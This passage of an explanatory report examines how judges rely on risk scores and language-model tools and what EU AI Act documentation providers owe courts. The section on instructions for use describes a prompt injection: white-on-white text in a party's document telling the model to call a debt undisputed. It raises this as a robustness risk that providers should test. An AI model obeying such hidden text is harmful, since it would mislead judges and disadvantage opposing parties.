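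Most of these cautions lower trust in every score by about the same amount. They include no error rate and don't let a judge identify which defendants' scores are wrong.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the warnings on 878 American lay people with jury experience, using fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. According to Max Planck Law's summary, the warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also became no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Writing the warnings in accessible language made essentially no difference, and neither did telling participants that the machine's predictions were not very accurate.

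A uniform discount may explain this pattern. If readers take ten points off every estimated risk, the defendants stay in the same order however plain the wording, so the readers are no better at telling who will reoffend.

Participants did follow the advice less often when they received feedback, rewards for correct answers and strong graphical warnings together. But they departed from it more when it was closer to the truth, so the stronger warning did harm.

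The participants were lay people deciding on bail, whereas the Wisconsin court wrote its warnings for judges passing sentence. The experiment cannot rule out that judges who see such scores every week might use the warnings better, but a court that relies on similar warnings now has good reason to test them on its own judges.

### Accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones

Rejecting advice more often is no improvement if the rejected advice was right. A measure of useful reliance should therefore include both the share of right outputs a user accepts and the share of wrong outputs the user rejects. In the test of the invented small-claims tool, 920 first suggestions were right and 80 were wrong. Four invented judges who reviewed all 1,000 might have done as follows.

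| Judge | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions rejected | Wrong suggestions let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 920 of 920 (100%) | 0 of 80 (0%) | 80 |
| Rejects a quarter at random | 690 of 920 (75%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 60 |
| Skims each precedent | 874 of 920 (95%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 60 |
| Reads each precedent | 874 of 920 (95%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 40 |

The judge who rejects at random and the judge who skims both let 60 wrong suggestions through. But the random judge also rejects 230 good suggestions, compared with 46 for the judge who skims, and has to search by hand after each rejection. Adding the percentage of good suggestions accepted to the percentage of wrong ones rejected gives a score of about 100 for any judge whose choices are unrelated to whether a suggestion is right. The judge who skims scores 120 and the judge who reads scores 145. Accuracy would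 also mislead, because the judge who accepts everything ends up with a relevant precedent in 92% of cases. Not every wrong suggestion that gets through counts as overreliance, since the judge may have had no way of noticing the error.

To calculate the two shares, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong, and they need enough wrong ones. The small-claims tool errs on 5% of typed files, so if a trial gave each judge ten typed files, about 60% of the judges would see no wrong suggestions and provide no data on overreliance. With risk scores, the outcome is also unknown for every defendant the court detains.

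### Eight judges and a defendant who did not exist

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points-based tool that some US courts use before trial. It uses the defendant's age, the pending charge and seven facts about earlier dealings with the justice system to calculate two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a new arrest and one for the risk of missing court. Each jurisdiction draws up a table that turns the scores into a recommendation, such as release with one phone call a month.

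Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, asked eight sitting state judges to think aloud while using the PSA. The judges averaged 16 years on the bench, and all came from districts that used the PSA. In video calls of about an hour, each judge decided what to do with a handful of defendants constructed from real Iowa cases. After each decision, the researchers showed the judge counterfactual explanations, which were single changes to the defendant's record that would have altered the PSA's recommendation. They then asked whether the judge wanted to revise the decision.

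The judges first took the hypothetical changes for new facts. One noticed that a defendant now seemed to have one missed hearing instead of two, and others wanted to know what the new pending charge was. Because the screen showed some changes that led to a stricter recommendation and others that led to a more lenient one, several judges could not work out which set of facts was true. When the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges set them aside, and one asked the question that became the paper's title. The researchers had hoped the judges would use the changes to assess how sensitive the tool was, but none of the eight did. Mistaking the changes for facts is more dangerous than ignoring them, because a judge may detain somebody over a hypothetical conviction.

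Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is to blame. Lawyers learn to ask whether a victim would have suffered harm if the defendant had acted differently in the case before the court. The PSA's counterfactuals instead change a criminal record that was already fixed at the time of arrest, to show how the tool works rather than to explain what the defendant did.

The display may instead account for the judges' behavior. The screen showed the stricter and more lenient changes side by side in two boxes and listed altered facts without a sentence such as "this has not happened", which a judge might have expected. Asking people whether they want to revise a decision also implies that something has changed. The researchers partly tested this by giving the last four judges a live presentation on what counterfactuals are and how to use them. Nearly all of these judges could then explain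 the idea correctly, yet they behaved much as the first four had. Better instruction was therefore not enough to change the judges' behavior, but the display stayed the same throughout. Everyone in the study had legal training, so it cannot show whether lawyers respond differently from other people.

Each explanation probably accounts for a different part of what happened. The display seems enough to explain why judges mistook hypothetical facts for real ones. Their refusal to use the changes once they understood them seems to come more from their view that their job is to decide about the person in the case. A simpler possible cause is also that several of the judges gave the PSA little weight to begin with, and so would have had little use for information about how it behaves. One said that they never looked at its recommendations when deciding in court.

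When prompted, one judge reasoned as the researchers had hoped, saying that if changing a single fact moved the recommendation by several steps, that would raise questions about the calculation. The judge could also imagine using a counterfactual at a hearing to decide which fact to ask the lawyers about. This suggests a different display, which nobody in the study tried: "The recommendation depends on the missed hearing in March. If that entry is wrong, the tool would recommend release with one phone call a month." Such a display refers to a fact the judge can check, and the judge doesn't have to imagine a different defendant.

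Eight judges are too few to support a general rule, even though they all reacted alike. If only 70% of judges would react this way, a random sample of eight would still be unanimous about one time in 17. These judges were also volunteers whom the researchers had approached directly or through other contacts, not a random sample. What judges say about their own reasoning may also differ from what they do. In *Loomis*, the trial judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without the COMPAS report. That may be true, but nobody can test it, and Yacoby and colleagues cite experiments in which people underestimated how much an algorithm had influenced them.

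### Why confidence is a poor substitute

Judges in an Italian survey liked counterfactuals much better. Parton, D'Ovidio and colleagues built a prototype that suggests how far a court should reduce a business's rent because of Covid-19 closures (*Artificial Intelligence and Renegotiation of Commercial Lease Contracts Affected by Pandemic-Related Contingencies*, 2022). They sent 600 artificial cases to 30 judges and trained the prototype on the 557 answers they received. Its suggestions differed from the judges' answers by about 11 percentage points on average.

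The researchers then surveyed 138 people with legal backgrounds. Each saw an artificial case with the suggested reduction, then the three facts that had contributed most to it, and then three counterfactuals. Judges' confidence in the suggestion rose markedly after they saw the main facts, while confidence in some other groups hardly changed. Judges rated the usefulness of having counterfactuals available at 4.25 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for law students.

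Parton and colleagues treat the higher confidence as partial support for their explanations, but the survey did not measure whether participants could tell a good suggestion from a bad one. The extra confidence was useful if the suggested reduction was close to what a court should order, but if it was 30 points off, the explanation made a mistake more persuasive. The survey also had no comparison group, so some participants may have become more confident because they had thought about the case for longer.

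The American and Italian results on counterfactuals are compatible because the researchers asked different questions. A judge may well think a feature would be useful and then ignore it when making a decision. Confidence can also grow without any new information. One of the American judges, on learning that the changes were hypothetical, said they would be "even more firmly convinced I was right". In the experiment on the Loomis warnings, confidence changed but bail decisions did not. A court that evaluates a tool by asking its judges whether they trust it or found the explanation helpful could therefore approve an explanation that prevents no errors.

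Satisfaction is also a poor measure of overreliance, because overreliance consists of errors that people did not notice and so cannot report. A judge who has accepted 60 irrelevant precedents without reading them, for example, has no reason to be dissatisfied.

### Risk scores in real courtrooms

Field studies of risk scores show less overreliance than critics feared. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk tools in criminal justice, most of it American and from 2010 to 2025. Most of the tools are older statistical models with a few inputs. The review includes the first randomised trial in real courtrooms, with 1,891 cases. Judges who received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without them.

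The 70% does not show whether the judges relied on the tool well, because they might have rejected the worst 30% of the recommendations or a random 30%. Following the tool more closely might not have helped either. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who analysed the trial, found that the recommendations alone had a higher misclassification rate than the judges did.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that a minority did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release defendants when the case report mentioned aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. A plain list of the tool's inputs might help judges override well. Judges who know that the score already includes earlier missed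 hearings have less reason to count them again and more reason to look for relevant facts that it leaves out. This is an inference from the pattern of overrides, and no experiment has tested it directly.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects and that the evidence does not suggest judges use them as a shortcut. In Virginia, the influence of the recommendations on sentencing declined over time. Albright (2025) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases, and found that a lenient recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. The two findings are compatible, since a large change in marginal cases can be a small change overall.

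Albright's explanation is that judges face less blame for releasing a defendant who commits a crime if they can point to a recommendation. If that is right, better explanations would not remove the effect, because it does not come from misunderstanding the tool. Institutions can add to the pressure to follow recommendations. One of the eight judges in the think-aloud study reported being asked to defer to the PSA. The trainers had actually told judges that they kept full discretion, but that nobody could evaluate the tool if judges never followed it.

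This evidence is only limited reassurance about tools that generate text. A risk score is one line on a report that a judge reads alongside the charge and the record, and most judges already have their own view of how dangerous a defendant is. But a judge who reads a summary instead of the file has no independent view to compare it with.

### Explanations that a reader can check

Language models are common in some courts. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, a random-sample survey cited in *From Process to Evidence* (2026), found that more than 60% of the 112 US federal judges who responded had used at least one AI tool in their work, and 30% had used AI for legal research. There are few experiments with these tools, but they are more relevant to the small-claims tool than the COMPAS studies are.

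Worledge and colleagues, whose own experiment follows, cite three studies from 2021 to 2025, conducted outside the courts, in which explanations increased people's reliance on wrong recommendations. Some of these explanations highlighted the parts of the input that had influenced the output, and others gave free-form reasons. Plausible reasons can make a wrong answer look carefully considered. Fok and Weld (2024) and Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations can help by giving people evidence they can use to verify the recommendation. Cited passages provide such evidence, unlike a bar chart of influential factors.

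Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, put this idea into practice for the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. When a company sues over a consumer debt and the debtor does not respond, the company can ask for a default judgment. Court staff have about four minutes per case to check that the papers meet the legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it and another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

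Their assistant uses a language model to check each requirement, such as whether the company sued within the time limit. The software first extracts quotations from the case file that bear on the requirement, then searches for each one in the original documents and discards any it cannot find. Finally, the model writes a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with reasons that cite the remaining quotations. This order prevents the tool from citing nonexistent passages, but the tool may still miss relevant ones.

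The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Averaged over the seven requirements, accuracy was about 88% without the assistant and 94% with it, so the assistant nearly halved the errors. Students who had it were also about a quarter faster. Their confidence rose by only 2.2 points out of 100, a difference that could be chance, so a survey of confidence would have missed most of the benefit.

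Average accuracy did not show how much the gains differed between requirements. On the requirement that the company not ask for more money than in its original complaint, average accuracy rose only from 90% to 91%. But students without the assistant caught 11 of the 18 defective cases, while students with it caught 17 and wrongly rejected a few more valid requests. That is a considerable improvement for absent debtors, who may otherwise have to pay too much.

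Those figures measure whether students judged the cases correctly, not whether they accepted the assistant's right recommendations and rejected its wrong ones. For the requirements the assistant got wrong, Worledge and colleagues compared students who had seen its recommendation with students who had reviewed the same case alone. They counted overreliance when the assisted student followed the mistake and the unassisted student got the requirement right, which is a fair test of whether a user could have noticed the error. Assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but still followed some that the others avoided. The numbers are small because the assistant was seldom wrong. For example, it misjudged whether the file contained a valid sworn declaration in about 4 of 204 reviews.

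The trial had no group that saw the recommendations without the quotations, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from citations and how much from a good recommendation. Human review also added little to the assistant's accuracy. Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, only one percentage point below the students who used it. The students did slightly better than the assistant on six of the seven, but the difference may have been due to chance. A court might still have good reasons to keep a person in charge, but this experiment gives little evidence that reviewers will correct the assistant's remaining errors.

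Court staff also work under different conditions from the students in the trial, who had more than twice as long per case, a checklist of requirements and no other work to do. With four minutes per case, unassisted reviewers would probably miss more, which would make the assistant look better by comparison. Assisted reviewers might also stop opening the quotations, but the trial cannot show how many would. An experienced court attorney may know where the common errors are and check more selectively than a student who has just learned the rules.

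Worledge and colleagues also report an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024) in which 206 law students read legal complaints. Highlighting passages in the complaint cut the time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. If the same holds for judges, the small-claims tool's provider might do better to highlight the important passages in the respondent's letter than to replace the letter with a summary.

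### Training judges on a tool's limits

The largest experiment with judges took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's judiciary to give trial judges JudgeGPT, a chatbot that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It draws on a library of Pakistani judgments and statutes and cites the passages it uses. They randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups. The first group, of 1,197 judges, received JudgeGPT and six 90-minute lectures on using it, which included examples of bad answers and practice in verifying citations. The second, of 180, received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology. The third, of 182, took only the general course.

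Judges with the targeted training used the tool about four times as much as those with the general course. They asked more often for help in improving or summarising text and less often for answers to open legal questions, where errors are harder to detect. This is the best evidence in any of these experiments that explaining a system's limits can change behaviour. The training probably worked because it influenced which tasks judges gave to the tool, whereas the Loomis warnings reach a judge who already has the score and must decide how much to believe it. The training was also much more extensive than a notice, with nine hours of lectures plus assignments.

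None of these experiments gave judges a model card, a short structured document that describes a model's intended uses, test results and limits. The closest comparisons are the Loomis cautions in length and the Pakistani course in content, and a court cannot assume from either that a card will change how its judges work.

Districts with more judges in the targeted-training group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of written judgments rose slightly, so far as the researchers could measure it. They measured quality partly by having a GPT model compare the same judge's judgments from before and after the training. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choice 70.6% of the time. This is only modest support for the measure, because guessing would produce agreement about half the time, though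 the lawyers agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

Appeal rates are a weak test of whether judges caught JudgeGPT's mistakes. Litigants who do not know that JudgeGPT helped to draft a judgment, or who cannot afford a lawyer, may not appeal a wrong decision. A judgment that cites an invented precedent would count in these records as a resolved case if nobody challenged it. Measuring useful reliance would require a sample of JudgeGPT's answers that independent lawyers had marked right or wrong, and a record of what the judges did with each. The platform's chat logs already contain the answers, so the researchers or the judiciary could do this without another experiment.

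## What the documentation contains

The people in these experiments read cautions, explanations or course notes prepared for them. Anyone preparing such material for a real court tool depends on what its makers recorded while building and testing it. In the EU, the AI Act prescribes most of these records. For the invented small-claims tool, they would form the following layers.

| Document | Who writes it | Who can read it | What it holds |
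|---|---|---|---|
| Full model documentation | The firm that trained the language model | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | How the firm designed and trained the model, and its reasons |
| Model information for builders | The same firm | The software company that builds the tool (the provider) | A shorter account of the model, its development and the origin of its data |
| Technical file | The provider | National authorities and assessors | The design, data, tests and risks of the whole tool |
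| Instructions for use | The provider | The court administration (the deployer) | Purpose, performance, limits and oversight measures |
| Page for judges | The administration, ideally with the provider and some judges | Judges | What a judge needs in order to use the tool on a file |

The Act does not prescribe the page for judges, although judges use the tool more than any of the other readers.

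### Which court tools need the documents

The technical file and the instructions for use are compulsory only for high-risk systems. On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), with examples from courts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the consultation closed in July and that the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November. The Commission acknowledges that even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably still start from them.

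| What the court tool does | Status in the draft |
|---|---|
| Selects precedents by analysing the facts of a case, and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Drafts decisions in small claims | High-risk |
| Groups similar claims, finds earlier outcomes and prepares text for the new decision | High-risk |
| Sorts incoming claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt |
| Searches published case law in ordinary language and summarises the results | Exempt |
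| Compares a judge's finished draft with the file to find facts it does not address | Exempt |
| Transcribes hearings | Not covered |
| Searches by keyword or area of law | Not covered |
| Arranges the events in the evidence into a chronology, without evaluating them | Not covered |

A tool covered by the Act's list of high-risk uses can be exempt if it does not profile people and does only narrow or preparatory work, or improves something a person has already finished. The provider must document its reasons for claiming the exemption and register the tool. Providers of tools outside the list do not have to do either.

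The small-claims tool matches the first row of the table. Having a judge make the final decision would not exempt it from the high-risk class, because the Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems.

It is less clear whether the system would be covered if the provider removed the precedents and sold only the summaries. A chronology is not covered, but the Commission suggests that a transcription tool might be if it also summarised or selected the key arguments. A summary of a respondent's letter has to select among the arguments, so it seems closer to the transcription tool that does this. The provider could reply that the judge still has the letter, but the judge can also look up the precedents.

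The Commission's treatment of transcription is more open to criticism. It accepts that a transcript can become part of the record and that its mistakes may affect fundamental rights, but it excludes the tool because the provider intends it only to record what people said. The judge can still play the recording, but will not do so without a reason to doubt the transcript. The Act gives the court no right to instructions stating how often the software mishears people with a strong accent.

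### When the duties begin

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744, amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include the administration of justice, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The delay was partly due to missing standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a technical standard recognised by the EU, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared. The new dates will not move if the other standards are late, so a provider may have to choose and defend its own way of measuring accuracy.

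Courts may have to wait until after December 2027 for documentation on tools they already use. The Act applies to a high-risk system that was in service before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities, which presumably include courts, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the small-claims tool entered service in 2026 and its design did not change significantly, the court administration could run it for almost four years before the Act entitled it to instructions for use. Until then, it would have to get them by contract.

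### The instructions for use

The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and comprehensible to deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page. Article 13 also lists the minimum contents, which the provider of the small-claims tool might fill in as follows.

| What Article 13 requires | Entry for the small-claims tool, version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| The provider's identity and contact details, and those of any authorised representative | The software company's name and support address. It is based in the EU and has no representative. |
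| The intended purpose | Summarising files and suggesting precedents in small claims, for judges who will also read the file. |
| The tested and expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and known circumstances that may affect them | The first suggestion was relevant in 95% of 800 typed files and 80% of 200 scanned files. Nobody has measured errors in the summaries, or tested whether text hidden in a party's document can change them. |
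| Known or foreseeable circumstances, in proper use or likely misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | A judge who reads only the summary may miss a defence. |
| Where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output | It gives a one-sentence reason for each suggestion. Nobody has tested whether these reasons are faithful. |
| When appropriate, performance for the people or groups on whom deployers will use it | People who file on paper get four times as many irrelevant first suggestions. There are no figures for people without a lawyer. |
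| When appropriate, specifications for the input, or relevant information about the training and test data | Typed or scanned files in the court's official language. The test files contained little handwriting. |
| Where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output | The order of the precedents reflects resemblance to the file, not legal authority. |
| Any changes the provider planned before release | Monthly additions to the database of judgments. |
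| Human oversight measures | A judge can leave the tool off for any case. The AI desk can switch it off for the whole court. |
| Computing needs, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates | It runs on the provider's servers. The provider will support version 1.0 for two years. |
| Where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs | The administration can export each entry, with the version and type of file. |

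In several entries, the provider admits that it has not run a test. One of these covers hidden text, a risk that a court may not think of. A party could add a sentence in white letters on a white page telling the model to describe the debt as undisputed, and the judge would not see it. Article 13 requires the provider to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity it has tested, so it must either run a test or say that it has not. Saying that it has not would probably not satisfy an authority, because the Act separately requires high-risk systems to resist such attacks.

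A provider could still follow the wording closely and be of little help to the court. Article 13 requires it to disclose known circumstances that may affect accuracy, but not the size of the effect. The provider could write "92% accurate; accuracy may be lower for scans" without disclosing that errors are four times as common on scans. A court could object that such instructions are incomplete. The Commission plans further guidelines on the high-risk requirements, which could settle the point by asking providers for separate figures wherever they have them.

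The phrases "where applicable" and "when appropriate" leave similar room for interpretation. A provider might argue that the entry on explanations does not apply because its tool cannot explain its outputs. But Article 13 also requires the provider to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. A provider whose tool showed only a score, with nothing to help anyone interpret it, would have trouble meeting that requirement, whatever it wrote in the instructions.

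Article 13 directs the instructions to the deployer, which for this tool is the court administration. An IT department could install the software from them and file them without any judge opening them. Article 13 also does not entitle a litigant to a copy. Under Article 86 of the Act, a litigant can ask what role the tool played in the decision, but the answer need not include the tool's error rate on scans.

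The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to enter them in a public EU database and upload the instructions for use. There are exceptions for law enforcement and migration, but not for the administration of justice. A litigant who knew the name of the tool could look up the entry and learn that paper files fare worse. Few litigants will know the name, and the instructions will be written in language suited to an administration. But a lawyer who handles many small claims could help many clients by finding the instructions once.

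### The technical file

The technical file contains the evidence for the results stated in the instructions. Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to prepare this file before release, to show that the system complies and to give authorities the information they need to check. Annex IV lists the file's minimum contents in nine parts.

| Part of Annex IV | Entry for the small-claims tool |
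|---|---|
| General description | Version 1.0, the court software it connects to, the judge's screen and the instructions for use |
| Design and development, including bought-in components, data and tests | Why the provider chose this language model and database, and dated, signed reports on the 1,000 test files |
| Monitoring, functioning and control | Known limits, and foreseeable failures such as a summary that omits a defence |
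| Suitability of the performance measures | Why the provider tested only the first suggestion, and what the judges counted as relevant |
| Risk management | What the provider did about judges relying on summaries alone, and why it accepts the remaining risk |
| Changes during the lifecycle | None so far |
| Standards applied | The standard on quality management |
| Declaration of conformity | The provider's signed statement that the tool meets the Act's requirements |
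| Monitoring after release | How the provider will collect and analyse errors that courts report |

Suppose two judges read each test file, and the provider counted a suggestion as right only if both found it relevant. In 24 of the 80 failures, one of the judges thought the precedent relevant. If one judge had been enough, the tool would have been wrong in 5.6% of files instead of 8%. Neither rule is wrong, but a competitor that used the looser one could advertise a better figure for an identical product. An authority could find the difference in the two technical files. A court choosing between the products would see only the instructions, which have to name the measure but need not include the test reports, so it would have to ask the providers which rule they used.

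*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) shows how much work the evidence takes. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with staff from an Italian bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a checklist of 94 items and 488 questions for tools that screen job applicants. Many of the questions would also suit a court tool, such as how the people who labelled the test data settled disagreements, and whether the test sample is large enough when the provider splits it into groups. The small-claims provider, with only 200 scans, could not confidently answer yes to the second question. The toolkit is meant to make developers think as well as collect evidence, but Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested whether it does so in practice.

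Under the Omnibus, small and medium-sized enterprises, and "small mid-caps" with fewer than 750 staff, may provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form that the Commission has to create. This matters for courts because firms that sell legal software are often small. The form simplifies how a company presents the information, but the company must still cover all nine parts. The form does not change the requirements of Article 13, so a court that buys from a ten-person company can expect instructions as complete as those from a multinational.

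Nobody outside the company has to read the technical file before a court starts using the tool. Under the EU AI Act, a provider shows compliance either through internal control or through assessment by an independent "notified body" (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025, *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*). For court tools the Act prescribes internal control, so the provider checks its own file and signs its own declaration.

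A national authority can later demand the file. The Omnibus generally puts the EU's AI Office in charge when one company makes both the model and the system, but court tools stay with the national authority. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documentation in accessible language through the national authority when they need it for their work. A litigant who suspects that the tool disadvantages people who file on paper could complain to such a body, but would have to persuade it that the complaint falls within its mandate.

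### What component suppliers have to pass on

The small-claims tool depends on a language model that another firm trained, but the tool's provider is responsible for the whole tool's compliance. A company that supplies a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks, writes two versions of its documentation. Punzi and colleagues describe the version for companies that build on the model as a strict subset of the version for the authorities. Those companies receive high-level information about the model, its development and the origin of its data. Only the AI Office and national authorities can demand details of the training methods, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them.

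This gap could undermine the provider's own tests. If the courts published the judgments from the 1,000 past files online and the model was trained on them, its training data would have included the precedents that judges cited in many of the test cases. The 92% would then overstate how well the model does on new disputes. The provider could not rule this out from a general statement that the training data included public web pages. If the supplier discloses when the model's training ended, the provider could test the tool on disputes that courts decided after that date.

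Article 25 is meant to close such gaps. As amended by the Omnibus, it requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model, tool or component to make a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers that publish free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The provider could therefore use a free text-recognition program without an agreement, but would need one for a language model it downloaded for free. The model's maker seems to have little reason to negotiate with every company that downloads it.

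A breach of these duties can cost up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Legal 500. That gives a large supplier a reason to sign an agreement, but a small court-software company still has little power over its terms. The Act provides for the AI Office to publish voluntary model terms to help with this, but the office had not published any when Punzi and colleagues wrote. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models includes a documentation form, but Punzi and colleagues find that it mostly follows the Act's division between builders and authorities.

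Article 25 also covers courts that adapt a product. If a court administration sets up a general-purpose assistant to select precedents from case files, it can become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider then has to give it adequate technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and ways the system fails, and grant it access for testing. The original provider has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. This exception could matter a great deal, since most of the national contacts who told CEPEJ about generative AI in their courts named off-the-shelf products. An administration that overlooks such a clause in the terms of service could have a provider's duties without the right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

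### Datasheets, cards and templates

Before the Act existed, researchers had developed forms that each describe a different part of an AI tool, and providers can use them to fill in parts of the technical file. In *TechOps* (2025), Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues review more than a dozen. Timnit Gebru and colleagues' "datasheets for datasets" became the model for documenting data, and Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019.

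| Form | What it describes | Entry for the small-claims tool |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset's purpose, contents, collection and upkeep | The database holds judgments that the higher courts have published since 2010. It leaves out unpublished decisions and most small-claims judgments. |
| Model card | A model's intended uses, test results and limits | The language model is for general writing and analysis. Its maker has not tested it on legal disputes in the court's language. |
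| System card | How models and other components work together | A program reads the scans, a search finds similar judgments, and the language model summarises the file and orders the results. |
| Use case card | The intended purpose and the people involved | Judges use the tool for small claims. Claimants and respondents are affected but do not see it. |

A court that received only the model card would learn nothing about scans, because the language model receives only text from a separate program. If that program drops a line, the model summarises what is left. Document names can also be misleading. Companies that build language models publish long "system cards" with new releases, but these mostly describe the model's abilities and risks, not products other companies build with it.

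Lucaj and colleagues find that none of the existing forms fully covers what the Act requires in a technical file. Their own set, TechOps, has separate templates for data, models and applications. The people responsible for each part fill in their own template and refer to the others, so the small-claims provider would not have to copy the language model's test results into its description of the tool. Each completed version stays unchanged, so a later reader can see what the tool was like at the time.

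Lucaj and colleagues tried the templates on real projects, including a neural network that finds the outline of a customer's body in photographs so that a clothing shop can recommend a size. It worked equally well across genders and skin tones but somewhat worse for some body shapes. Its errors were smaller than those of a trained person with a tape measure, but the researchers advise developers to test the complete system as well, because small errors can grow as they pass from one component to the next. The same could happen with scanned files. A program that misreads one word in a hundred may look excellent on its datasheet, but if it misreads the "not" in "I did not receive the goods", a summary of the file will reverse the defence.

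Lucaj and colleagues also interviewed 15 potential users of the templates. Eight worried about duplicating information across the three forms, and seven feared that the templates were so comprehensive that they would overwhelm someone who had only one task. Some said developers would mostly record only what software could log for them while they were coding. Automatic records would capture the size of a dataset but probably not why small-claims judgments were left out, which a court would want to know. Most participants were researchers or developers with a technical background. Two were legal researchers, who found that the templates helped people from different disciplines understand each other, but nobody from a court took part. The interviews are therefore better evidence about whether companies will fill in the templates than about whether courts can use the completed templates.

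### A public record in two tiers

Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the public body that uses a tool writes a record of it, and the government publishes the record online for anyone to read. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions with public effect or that deal directly with the public. Central government departments must follow the standard. Tier 1 of the record is a short description in plain English of what the tool does and why the body uses it. Tier 2 gives more detail for readers such as journalists and researchers, covering the tool's owner and supplier, its place in the decision process, the model and data, and the risks and impact assessments.

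For the small-claims tool, Tier 1 might read: "Judges in small claims can use software that summarises the case file and suggests earlier judgments. The judge reads the file and decides the case. To ask about the software, contact the court's AI desk." Tier 2 would name the companies and report the results for typed and scanned files.

A respondent who read Tier 1 would know that such a tool exists, which Article 13 does not ensure. They would not learn from the record whether the judge had used the tool in their case. In England and Wales, the court service is an agency of the Ministry of Justice, so the standard can cover tools that the service provides, but hardly an assistant that an independent judge chooses personally. The two tiers also apply the layered structure that ISO recommends for legal documents, though Tier 2 may be too technical for a litigant and too brief for an auditor.

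### How complete the documents are

Researchers have mostly studied model cards, because thousands of them are public on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 of them and found that the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete, according to *MetaGAI* (2026).

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face model cards and found that over 90% described the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. About 60% covered uses for which the model is unsuitable, and at most about 20% discussed interpretability, meaning how well people can understand the model's outputs. The high figure for evaluation is not evidence of progress since the 2024 study, because the two studies are not comparable. The 100 cards covered a deliberately wide range of models, whereas the 32,111 cards in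 the 2024 study probably included many for models that hobbyists had uploaded with hardly any description. The results also depend on what the researchers counted, since a card can name a metric without explaining how anyone tested the model.

The gaps matter because a court depends on the items that are most often absent. If the maker of the language model does not list unsuitable uses, the provider of the small-claims tool cannot learn whether the maker would advise against summarising legal documents, and the judge's page will lack that warning too. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) compared ten model cards with 26 guidelines on AI ethics and several documentation frameworks and studies. Developers emphasised their models' capabilities and reliability, and tended to overlook explainability, fairness and user autonomy. Ten cards are too few to measure how common this is, but the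 pattern fits the larger samples.

More recent work suggests that the gaps persist. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined machine-readable component lists that software had generated for models on Hugging Face. Nearly all the lists identified the model, but the fields taken from model cards had the largest gaps, and information specific to AI transparency was sparse or absent. According to the study, counting filled fields can also overestimate quality. An entry such as "Performance may vary" fills the limitations field but would not help a judge decide what to do with a scanned letter.

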